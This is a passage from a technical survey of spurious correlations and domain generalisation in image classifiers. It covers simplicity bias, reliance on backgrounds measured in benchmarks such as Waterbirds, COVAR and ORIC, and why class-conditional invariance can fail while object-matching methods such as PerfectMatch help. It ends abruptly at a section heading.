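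Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, relate this bias to the amount of data. In their account, a more complex rule is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the extra length of the rule itself. For example, if a classifier predicts labels from the background with 85% accuracy, the corrections take about 0.61 bits per photograph. With a shape rule that is 95% accurate, they take about 0.29 bits. If the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it shortens the total description only after about 31,000 photographs. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the order their theory predicts. More data can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning, so it is not always safer.

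Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that ERM can rely on the background even when the background only partly predicts the label and a simple linear rule based on shape predicts it perfectly. They identify two mechanisms.

The first concerns the size of the weights. A *maximum-margin* classifier uses the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, on images of handwritten digits, these weights must grow with the training set. Classifying every animal by shape therefore needs larger weights than classifying only the few on unusual ground that way. The classifier can keep its total weight smaller by using the background for the typical photographs and only enough shape to classify the exceptions.

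Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If there are as many exceptions as typical photographs, r is close to 1 and w must be close to zero.

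The second mechanism is the slowness of gradient descent. Suppose the shape always indicates the correct class and the background matches that class with probability p. At the start of training, every example has roughly the same influence, so the first step changes the weights on shape and background in the ratio 1 to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. At p = 0.9, the background gets 80% as much weight as the shape. In the simplest version of this problem, with two kinds of animal and two kinds of ground, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background no weight. Gradient descent approaches this classifier so slowly that the ratio of background weight to shape weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the ratio means squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

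To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which a misleading cue was uncorrelated with the label, then duplicated the examples in which the cue matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new images and did not change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the larger dataset relied more on the cue.

Progress is slow because examples that a network classifies well have little effect on its weights, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's influence is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An image of a cow that the model already classifies correctly with 99% confidence because of the grass has a fiftieth of the influence of one it classifies with 50%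 confidence.

The strength of a cue in the input matters as well as its reliability. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model in which the causal feature is always right and has strength β_c, while the spurious feature has strength β_s and matches the label with probability α. Its condition for simplicity bias is

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

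When the background matches 85% of the time, the condition holds if the background is more than about 1.43 times as strong as the shape. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a small neural network. In its setup, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, but a simple linear cue is correlated with the label. During training, the linear cue competes with the true pattern and eventually suppresses it.

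In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *availability*, meaning how easily a model can extract it, from how well it predicts the label. In one experiment, the colours of a square and a circle both helped predict the class. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the animal does. In another experiment, with birds on land and water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than the best statistical classifier would, even though the bird features predicted the class 99% of the time. So the 95% case in the worked example shows what an ideal learner would do, but a real network may still fail.

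Simplicity bias can also help if the causal feature is the easier one to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns features at more even rates. On images of digits with an added misleading pixel, stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright.

The correlation affects the representation as well as the final classifier. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, trained networks on coloured digits. As they strengthened the correlation between colour and digit, the networks' last hidden layer contained more information about the colour and less about the digit, even though the networks were trained only to name the digit.

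### When a better estimate of the shape is enough

Whether a better estimate of the shape can solve the problem depends on how much the rest of the image reveals about the label. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) distinguish two cases. Causal features are *fully informative* if, once they are known, the rest of the image gives no further information about the label in any domain, and *partially informative* if it still gives some in at least one domain.

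The 75% in the worked example could arise whether the causal features are fully or partially informative. If the photographs are sharp but the network is poor, the features are fully informative. A better network could raise the figure to 95%, and the classifier would then rely on shape. But if the animals are as hard to make out as the silhouettes at dusk in the previous section, and nobody could do better than 75% from their shape, the features are partially informative. A better network will not help, and accuracy can reach 75% in the target only if it falls from 85% to 75% in the sources.

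Ahuja and colleagues expect causal features to be fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, except where blurred objects lead labellers to rely on the background. Causal features can also be only partially informative because the label affects another part of the input, as the harvest affected the reading on the scale.

Even with full information, ERM can fail in a new domain. Ahuja and colleagues analyse linear classifiers, assuming a clear gap between the shapes of the two classes and no new shapes in the target. They prove that ERM generalises, even if it gives the background some weight, when the sources contain every combination of shape and background found in the target, which is the condition from the previous section. If the target contains new values of the background, ERM can fail, because many classifiers fit the source data equally well and most of them use the background.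 For example, suppose the weight on the background is half the weight on the shape. The shape always determines the prediction when both cues have strength 1, as in training, but a background of strength 3 would outweigh it.

In one synthetic test with fully informative features, ERM had an error rate of 42%. Ahuja and colleagues reduced this to zero by penalising the variance of the classifier's output, which discourages the use of more features than necessary.

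### Changed correlations and new backgrounds

In the worked example, the target has the same backgrounds as the sources, but their link with the class is reversed. A target could instead contain backgrounds that never appeared in training, such as snow. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the first kind of change *correlation shift* and the second *diversity shift*. They start from the standard graph and measure both shifts on a scale from 0 to 1. For a domain factor with separate values z, such as types of ground, the measures are

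diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|

where p refers to the source and q to the target. The first line adds up the values of z that occur in only one of the two. The second adds up the values that occur in both, and its inner sum is over the labels y. The square root gives less weight to backgrounds that are rare in either place.

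In the worked example, grass and sand each appear in half the photographs in both the source and the target, so the diversity shift is zero. On grass, the probability of a cow falls from 0.85 to 0.10 and the probability of a camel rises from 0.15 to 0.90, a total change of 1.5. The total is the same on sand, and the correlation shift is

½ × (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5) = 0.75

In a different target, 40% of the photographs show snow and the rest follow the same pattern as the pooled sources. The correlation shift is zero and the diversity shift is 0.2. The source data do not determine what a classifier will do with snow. If it relies on the shape, it will score 75% on the snow photographs and 81% overall. If it treats snow as pale sand and labels every animal there a camel, it will score 50% on the snow photographs and 71% overall.

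Diversity shift also covers features that disappear. In *iDAG*, Huang, Wang and colleagues give the example of colour, which a model may learn to use in one domain but which may be missing in another.

The domain factor is hidden in real images, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts by training a network to tell source examples from target examples and analysing the features it uses. They found that most datasets have mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, which has four artistic styles, and in Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs, while correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits. The estimates can also reveal changes that are hard to see, such as a noticeable correlation shift between the ImageNet photograph collection and ImageNet-V2, a newer version that looks much like the original.

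The distinction affects which training methods work. Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with ERM on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. Five methods ranked above ERM on one group of datasets and below it on the other.

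## How much image models rely on background

Researchers measure how much an image model relies on background by changing the background and recording how much accuracy falls. It is hard to change only the background. Photos from a camera at a new site also differ in lighting and angle, and a program that replaces the grass under a cow may distort the image of the cow.

### New sites and artificial datasets

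Beery and colleagues used 57,868 photographs from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs to recognise 15 classes of animal, using images from ten of the sites. It misclassified 19% of photographs taken at those sites on other days, but 41% of those from nine new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the difference.

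The background explains only part of the gap in error rates between familiar and new sites. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested a network on photographs cropped to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, narrowing the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. Some of the cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, which changes the look of the animal as well as its surroundings. The standard graph includes all these differences in the domain factor X_n, though not all of them are background in the everyday sense.

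Artificial datasets vary only the background. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water and most landbirds are on land. Researchers measure accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background, and call the lowest the *worst-group accuracy*.

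A high average accuracy can hide serious failure on one group. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.5% for a network trained with ERM, but a worst-group accuracy of 54.4%. Worst-group accuracy also varies widely between studies. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) used a corrected version of the dataset and a differently pretrained network. Their average was almost the same, at 94.0%, but worst-group accuracy was 88.5%.

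Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues released Spawrious, a dataset of synthetic pictures of dogs, in 2023. Each breed appears against one type of background in training and another in the test. Janouskova and colleagues trained a small modern network, ConvNeXt, on the full pictures, and it scored 38% in the test. When they trained and tested it on crops of the dogs, it scored 94%. The 38% is unstable, because test scores varied widely between networks saved at different points in training, although nearly all of them did well on pictures with the training backgrounds. SigLIP2, a larger model not trained on Spawrious, scored 95% on the full pictures. The breeds are therefore easy to tell apart, and the small network failed because the background was an easier cue in its training set.

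### The cost of editing a photograph

Datasets like these show what a network can learn from an extreme correlation. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) studied what networks learn from ordinary photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and moved the objects onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from another photograph of the same class, so a bird might move from one branch to another. In a second version, it came from a class chosen at random. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class.

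The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on photographs of the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

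Both copies lose about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but for different reasons. The first loses 13.9 points when the object moves to another background of its own class, and only 6.0 more when the class of the background changes. The second loses 6.4 points at the first change and 14.3 more at the second. The two therefore rely on background to different degrees, which the last row, where guessing would score 11%, confirms. Without the same-class version, they would have appeared to rely on it equally.

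Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the many backgrounds they tried made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective single insect background fooled the network on 52% of the non-insect objects.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used a graded scale of mismatch between object and background instead of comparing only matching and mismatched backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes to obtain 1,137 empty scenes, and pasted in other objects. They defined the distance between an object and a scene as the distance between the object's class and the class originally in the scene. For example, a hen is close to a scene that used to contain another bird. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the weights that ten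 trained classifiers use to recognise each class.

All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing between 9 and 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. Every image in this comparison is a composite, so pasting alone cannot explain the trend. The trend also remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and for visible seams around it. The choice of scale matters, however. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a differently shaped curve, and accuracy rose with distance on some scenes, more often human surroundings than natural ones.

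The models relied more on the objects than on the scenes. On objects against plain backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. On the empty scenes, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

Bersch and colleagues examined a network that divides an image into small patches and combines them into a single answer. In a minority of its errors, the network had detected the right object in many individual patches but still gave the wrong combined answer. A simple method of re-ranking the answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it.

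### New backgrounds for CLIP

CLIP is a *vision-language model* that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It classifies a photograph by picking the class name that fits best, so it needs no training on the classes. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) built the COVAR dataset to test how much CLIP and similar models depend on background.

One study used 50 photographs of each of 33 ImageNet classes, ranging from zebras and slugs to stoves and submarines. An image-editing model put every object into 20 new settings, including a beach, a railway track, a living room and a city at night, which produced 33,000 images. ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, then classified these images by choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 52.2%, on average 23.78 points lower than on the original photographs.

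The effect ranged from little or nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to a drop of more than 50% for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Water ouzels live along fast streams, and Agarwal and colleagues show a case in which CLIP correctly identified one from the water around it.

Of 11 further changes tested on each edited image, changing the object's size mattered most. Adding scenery around the object, so that it filled less of the picture, cut ViT-B/16's accuracy to 25.0%. The model misclassified a shrunken elephant on a railway track as a freight car.

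Across 18 versions of CLIP and related models, accuracy on the new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%, and larger models generally did better.

### Why few errors point to the background

The same paper also finds that CLIP's errors on unedited photographs seldom come from the background, which appears to contradict its other findings. To find what supported a wrong answer, Agarwal and colleagues divide the image into regions, block the model's access to each in turn, and identify the regions whose removal most lowers that answer's score. They count the error as background-driven if these regions lie mainly in the background. By this measure, the background drives 9.1% of errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

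Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). It has an easy part, with backgrounds on which CLIP does well, and a hard part, with backgrounds on which it does badly. They intended the gap in performance between the two parts to show reliance on background. Agarwal and colleagues object that the parts also differ in other ways, such as the poses of the flamingos.

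The 9.1% and 6.7% are shares of the errors, not of all photographs. This must be so because confusion between similar-looking classes accounts for 60.4% on CounterAnimal, while CLIP misclassifies less than half of the photographs in either part. Multiplying each share by the error rate gives the proportion of all photographs with a background-driven error.

| Images | Misclassified | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as a share of all images |
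|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, easy part | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0% |
| CounterAnimal, hard part | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe the shares in the first two rows as nearly identical. As a proportion of all images, background-driven errors are about 70% more common in the hard part, but they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two parts.

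A similar estimate is possible for COVAR. CLIP misclassified about 24% of the original photographs. If the background caused 9.1% of those errors, as it did across ImageNet, it caused errors on about 2.2% of the photographs. The rise from 2.2% to 7.5% would then account for little more than a fifth of the 23.78-point drop.

One explanation for the rest is that the method detects misleading backgrounds but not the loss of helpful ones. Suppose CLIP cannot distinguish a jaguar from a cheetah by its coat alone, but answers "jaguar" when the background is rainforest. If the same animal were shown on a beach, CLIP might answer "cheetah", and the image regions supporting that answer would be on the animal. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, even though the change of background caused it. In ordinary photographs the background usually fits the object, so a model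 can rely heavily on the background and still make few errors because of it.

The other explanation is that the editing itself affected accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues instructed the editing model to leave the object intact, but they do not report a control like the same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues. Their images could supply one, since some of the 20 settings suit some of the classes. For example, the model edited images of camels in the desert as much as images of camels in a living room, so the difference in accuracy between them would be better evidence of reliance on background. Until someone makes that comparison, the 23.78 points are best read as the combined effect of new backgrounds and editing.

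### Models that answer questions about images

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked newer vision-language models, which can answer questions in words, whether a given object was in a photograph. They first took 50 questions from an older benchmark and changed the object but not the photograph. For a picture of a baseball field, they asked about a large vehicle, which was present, instead of a bat. For a rural scene with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, neither of which was present.

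GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50. Li and colleagues attribute the fall purely to the mismatch between object and scene, because the images are identical. But the objects are different, and an out-of-place object may also be small or partly hidden. Fifty questions are also too few for a precise estimate.

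Li and colleagues' full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. They found objects that were present but unexpected by giving GPT-5 a list of the larger objects in a photograph, without the photograph itself, and keeping the smaller objects that it predicted were absent. They found objects that were absent but plausible by using CLIP to pick those that best matched a similar photograph. Of the 18 vision-language models tested, Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest, at 79.6, followed by GPT-5 at 78.6. GPT-5 missed 29% of the objects that were present and reported 11% of the absent ones as present.

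Object size does not explain the whole difference from the older benchmark. GPT-5 found 94% of large objects on the older benchmark and 84% on this one, and it found 78% and 68% of small objects. But the questions are hard by design, so the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to replace one object with another that rarely appears with the other objects in the scene, then asked models about an object they had left unchanged. Accuracy on the unchanged object fell in all nine models tested, by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 8.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The small drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not indicate better recognition, because even before the edit it found only 70% of these objects, the lowest figure of the nine. It was also right about 98% of absent objects, so it seems to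 have favoured the answer "no".

Xu and colleagues also asked about absent objects that often appear with the one they had removed. All nine models answered these questions more accurately after the edit, by 0.2 to 10.2 points, because they gave fewer false alarms. The experiment concerns companion objects more than scenery. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that traces of editing could affect the answers, and they discarded poor images by hand to reduce this risk.

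*Causal-HalBench* suggests that newer models may be more susceptible to such associations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* gives this some support, reporting that accuracy on the untouched object fell by 3.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 5.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5-9B on the same test. Two models are not enough to establish a trend.

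That paper also measures how often a model reports an object when only its usual surroundings are visible. The rate was 61% when the researchers blanked out the object, 65% when they painted over it to match the scene, and 56% in photographs that showed the usual surroundings without the object. The last figure is the most convincing, because a blank patch can keep the object's outline, so the first may partly measure recognition of its shape. Further training to weaken the association between objects and their surroundings reduced all three rates to between 12% and 23%.

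The only large commercial models in these three studies are GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

### When the background is useful evidence

Janouskova and colleagues argue that not every link between object and background is spurious. A dog in a photograph may be too small to identify on its own, but easy to identify from the owners beside it. They cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which one classifier learned from the objects alone and another from the backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

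In the paper's own method, a detector draws boxes around possible objects, and the classifier makes one prediction from the full image and another from a crop of the most promising box. The method weights each prediction by how clearly the detector found an object, then keeps the more confident one. The table compares this method with using the full image alone and the crop alone. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and positions.

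| Test set | ConvNeXt: full image | ConvNeXt: crop | ConvNeXt: combined | SigLIP2: full image | SigLIP2: crop | SigLIP2: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| CounterAnimal, easy part | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| CounterAnimal, hard part | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
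| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

Cropping lowers SigLIP2's accuracy by five points on ImageNet, where backgrounds are mostly typical, partly because some boxes are drawn around the wrong thing. On a subset of ImageNet with especially strong links between object and background, the combined method did better when the detector was given the correct label, so it could search for the right object. The gains from combining are small on ImageNet, and Janouskova and colleagues note that averaging two predictions tends to help anyway.

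The CounterAnimal rows support the objection of Agarwal and colleagues. Cropping only narrows the gap between the two parts from 15.6 to 11.5 points for ConvNeXt, and from 9.5 to 7.9 for SigLIP2. The crops still contain some background, but most of the gap probably has other causes.

Cropping also enlarges the object, which matters because shrinking it did so much harm in COVAR. On ObjectNet, cropping to the centre of the image, wherever the object was, raised ConvNeXt from 25.7% to 37.5%, almost as much as cropping to the object. On ImageNet-A, the same centre crop reached only 13.8%, so finding the object mattered much more there.

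A dataset of fungi provides the clearest case for keeping the background. ConvNeXt scored 45.0% when trained and tested on cropped images, compared with 47.6% when trained and tested on full images. BioCLIP, a vision-language model for biology, scored 18.6% on full images and 13.6% on cropped ones without further training. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that the surroundings help because fungus species are tied to particular environments, although the fungus was also harder to locate than the subjects of their other datasets.

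The standard graph allows the link between X_c and X_n to change arbitrarily in a new domain, but in some of these cases the link is more stable than that. If a fungus grows only on birch, the birch is good evidence in any forest, and a classifier that ignores it loses accuracy unnecessarily. The link between cows and grass is less reliable because it depends on where farmers keep their animals.

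Choosing the more confident prediction does not distinguish between these two kinds of link, because a classifier can be confident for the wrong reason, as in the previous section's worked example. On Spawrious, where the backgrounds are designed to mislead, ConvNeXt scored 94% on the crops alone but 83% with the combined method, because the full-image prediction was sometimes both wrong and more confident.

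## Which invariance the graph calls for, and how matching enforces it

Many methods compare source domains by imposing an *invariance condition* on the representation φ(X), which requires some distribution involving φ(X) to be the same in every domain. If that distribution is badly chosen, the condition can exclude the causal factor X_c and admit the background.

### Three conditions on a representation

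The conditions in common use differ in what they hold fixed when they compare domains.

- *Domain invariance* requires φ(X) to be independent of the domain D. The representations of all the photographs from one country must have the same distribution as those from another.
- *Class-conditional invariance* requires φ(X) to be independent of D given the class Y. Cows in one country must have the same distribution of representations as cows in the other, and likewise for camels.
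- *Object invariance* requires φ(X) to be independent of D given the object O, which is the set of inputs that share one value of X_c. Photographs of one particular cow must have the same distribution of representations in both countries.

Several methods aim at domain invariance. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) train a second network to predict the domain from the representation, and train the representation to make that prediction fail. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) summarises CORAL as aligning the mean and covariance of the representations across domains. MMD uses a more general distance between distributions. Each method has a class-conditional version that compares the domains one class at a time.

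Domain invariance limits accuracy when the classes have different proportions in different domains. Suppose 80% of the photographs from one country show cows, but only 20% of those from another do. If φ(X) has the same distribution in both, a classifier that uses it labels the same share q of photographs "cow" in both. Its error rate is then at least |0.8 − q| in one country and |q − 0.2| in the other. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error across the two countries is at least 30%. Mahajan and colleagues credit Akuzawa and colleagues with describing this trade-off between accuracy and invariance in 2019.

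Class-conditional invariance avoids the problem because it compares cows only with cows. But Mahajan and colleagues show that X_c does not generally satisfy this condition either.

### What d-separation implies

In their graph, the object O is a cause of both X_c and the domain factor X_n. The domain D also affects X_n, and it may be correlated with O because different countries have different cows. Writing a double-headed arrow for a correlation, these paths connect D to X_c:

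D ↔ O → X_c

D ↔ Y_true → O → X_c

D → X_n ← O → X_c

D → X_n → X ← X_c

The last two paths contain a common effect, so they create no dependence unless we condition on X_n or X. The other two paths are open, so X_c depends on the domain.

Conditioning on the true class Y_true blocks the path that runs through it, which is why class-conditional invariance works when class proportions change. But the path D ↔ O → X_c does not pass through the class, so it stays open. Conditioning on the recorded label Y does not block it either, since Y is only an effect of X_c. The object O lies on both paths, and an arrow leads from it towards X_c, so conditioning on O blocks both. Object invariance is therefore the only one of the three conditions that X_c is sure to satisfy.

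For example, suppose calves are more common in one place than in another. A representation that records an animal's shape exactly will then have a different distribution for cows in the two places, so it violates class-conditional invariance even though it contains no information about the background.

Mahajan and colleagues also conclude that no function of X_c satisfies class-conditional invariance without further assumptions, but this is too strong. If X_c determines the label, a representation consisting only of the correct label is a function of X_c, and it satisfies the condition because it is constant within each class. Class-conditional invariance therefore permits good classifiers, along with some bad ones.

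Zhang and colleagues treat equal feature distributions across source domains as a consequence of causal invariance, and derive DANN, MMD and CORAL from it. In the graph above, equal feature distributions follow from causal invariance only if X_c has the same distribution in every domain.

A weaker requirement is enough for the class-conditional methods. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if P(X_c given Y) is the same in every domain, and X_c determines the label without error, then a representation that satisfies class-conditional invariance is independent of the domain given X_c. The proof has three steps:

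1. Within a class, D is independent of φ(X) by the condition and of X_c by assumption.
2. Within a class, D is still independent of φ(X) after conditioning on X_c as well.
3. Since X_c determines Y, conditioning on Y adds nothing, so D is independent of φ(X) given X_c alone.

The second step needs the faithfulness assumption, which rules out coincidental independence. Suppose half the cows in each country are calves, and all animals stand on grass in one country and on sand in the other. A feature that equals 1 for adults on grass and for calves on sand is 1 for half the cows in both countries, so it satisfies the condition. But anyone who knows that a cow is an adult can tell the country from the feature.

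### A counterexample in two dimensions

Mahajan and colleagues built a small example in which class-conditional invariance leads to the wrong feature. The two inputs are

x₁ = x_c + a

x₂ = a

and the label is 1 whenever x_c is at least 0. One could think of x_c as the true level of a substance in a patient's blood, measured relative to the threshold for a disease. Then a is the offset of a badly calibrated instrument, x₁ its reading for the patient and x₂ its reading when empty. The offset is 1 in one source domain, 2 in the other and 0 in the target. The levels in each group of patients follow a uniform distribution over the range shown.

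| Domain | Offset a | x_c if ill | x_c if healthy | x₁ if ill | x₁ if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In the source domains, the higher offset exactly cancels the lower levels of the second group of patients. Within each class, the reading x₁ therefore has the same distribution across the source domains, as class-conditional invariance requires. A threshold of 1.5, halfway between the classes, classifies every source patient correctly.

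In the target, all healthy patients still fall below 1.5, but so do three quarters of the ill ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%. Any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the source data perfectly, but even the best of them, 1, gives only 75% accuracy in the target.

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals x_c, so a threshold of 0 gives 100% accuracy in all three domains. Yet this feature violates class-conditional invariance, because among ill patients it ranges from 1 to 3 in one source domain and from 0 to 2 in the other. Object invariance correctly rules out x₁ and allows x₁ − x₂. For a patient with a level of 1.5, x₁ is 2.5 on the first instrument and 3.5 on the second, while x₁ − x₂ is 1.5 on both.

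### The slab experiment

The counterexample depends on P(X_c given Y) differing between the source domains. Mahajan and colleagues also tested a case where it is the same across them, using a synthetic dataset that Shah and colleagues designed to study simplicity bias.

Each example has two features. The simple feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, except in a share of examples where it is close to zero and uninformative. This share is 0% in the first source domain, 10% in the second and 100% in the target. The other feature is causal. Its range is divided into seven bands, or slabs, that alternate between the two classes, so a classifier needs several boundaries to use it. The slabs have the same relationship to the label in every domain, but the label is flipped in 10% of examples, which limits a classifier that uses only the slabs to about 90% accuracy.

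The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The last two methods penalise differences between the representations of paired examples from different domains.

| Method | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.0% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 94.8% | 53.0% |
| MMD | 95.9% | 62.9% |
| CORAL | 96.0% | 63.1% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 96.0% | 55.9% |
| Class-conditional MMD | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Class-conditional CORAL | 96.0% | 64.7% |
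| Pairs chosen at random within a class | 96.1% | 59.5% |
| Pairs from the same slab | 97.8% | 77.8% |

There are already signs of the result in the figures for the second source domain, where 90% of examples can be classified by the simple feature and the rest resemble the target. A model that classifies 57.6% of the remaining examples correctly should score about 90 + 5.8 = 95.8% in this domain, close to ERM's 96.0%. The same calculation for pairs from the same slab gives 97.8%, which matches the observed accuracy. A 20-point difference in the target is therefore only a 2-point difference in the source data.

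Because the slabs have the same distribution in both source domains, the result about P(X_c given Y) suggests the class-conditional methods should have worked. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the simple feature first and keeps it, because a slightly shifted version of it also satisfies the condition.

A representation based on the simple feature alone can satisfy the condition only approximately. In the second source domain, the uninformative values have the same distribution in both classes. To satisfy the condition exactly, the representation would have to give these values the same distribution as the other values of each class, which would make the two classes identical. But the violation is small, since it involves a tenth of the examples in one domain, and a weak penalty would allow it.

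The penalties were indeed weak. Mahajan and colleagues tuned each method on source data, where using the simple feature lowers accuracy only slightly. For all six distribution-matching methods they chose the smallest penalty weight they tried, 0.01 or 0.1, compared with 1 for the two pairing methods. Weak enforcement may therefore explain part of the failure. Unlike the others, the winning method was also given the slab each example came from. Its score shows how much the right pairs help, but a learner without that information would still have to find them.

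### Training with known objects

The method with the right pairs, which Mahajan and colleagues call PerfectMatch, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. With the classifier split into a representation φ and a final stage w, it minimises

Σ_d L_d(w(φ(X)), Y) + λ Σ dist(φ(xⱼ), φ(xₖ))

L_d is the classification loss in domain d. The second sum runs over pairs of inputs from different domains that show the same object, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the classification loss, the network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every input the same representation.

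A penalty of zero requires more than object invariance. Suppose a cow stands on grass in 90% of its photographs in each of two countries. Given the cow, the ground is independent of the country, so a representation could record the ground and still satisfy object invariance. But some matched pairs will show the cow on grass in one country and on sand in the other, and the penalty is zero only if their representations are equal. The penalty can therefore remove a background whose link with the class is the same in all the source domains, which no comparison of distributions between those domains could detect.

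Mahajan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from each source domain and a suitable λ, minimising this loss gives the best possible classifier. They assume that the domain's effect on an object is partly random. Without randomness, a network can learn to undo the changes it has seen. For example, if one domain contains upright digits and the other contains the same digits turned by exactly 30°, the network could turn the second set back by 30°. All the pairs would match, but the network would fail at other angles. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such data, and conjecture that limits on the size of the model make this solution less likely in practice. The theorem also does not cover their two-dimensional counterexample, because every input in a given domain has the same offset.

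Mahajan and colleagues say in slides about the work that the matching penalty is not guaranteed to recover the true causal features, because the data do not identify X_c. Even with matching, the standard graph's requirement that the target contain no new values of X_c still applies.

### Finding the pairs when objects are unknown

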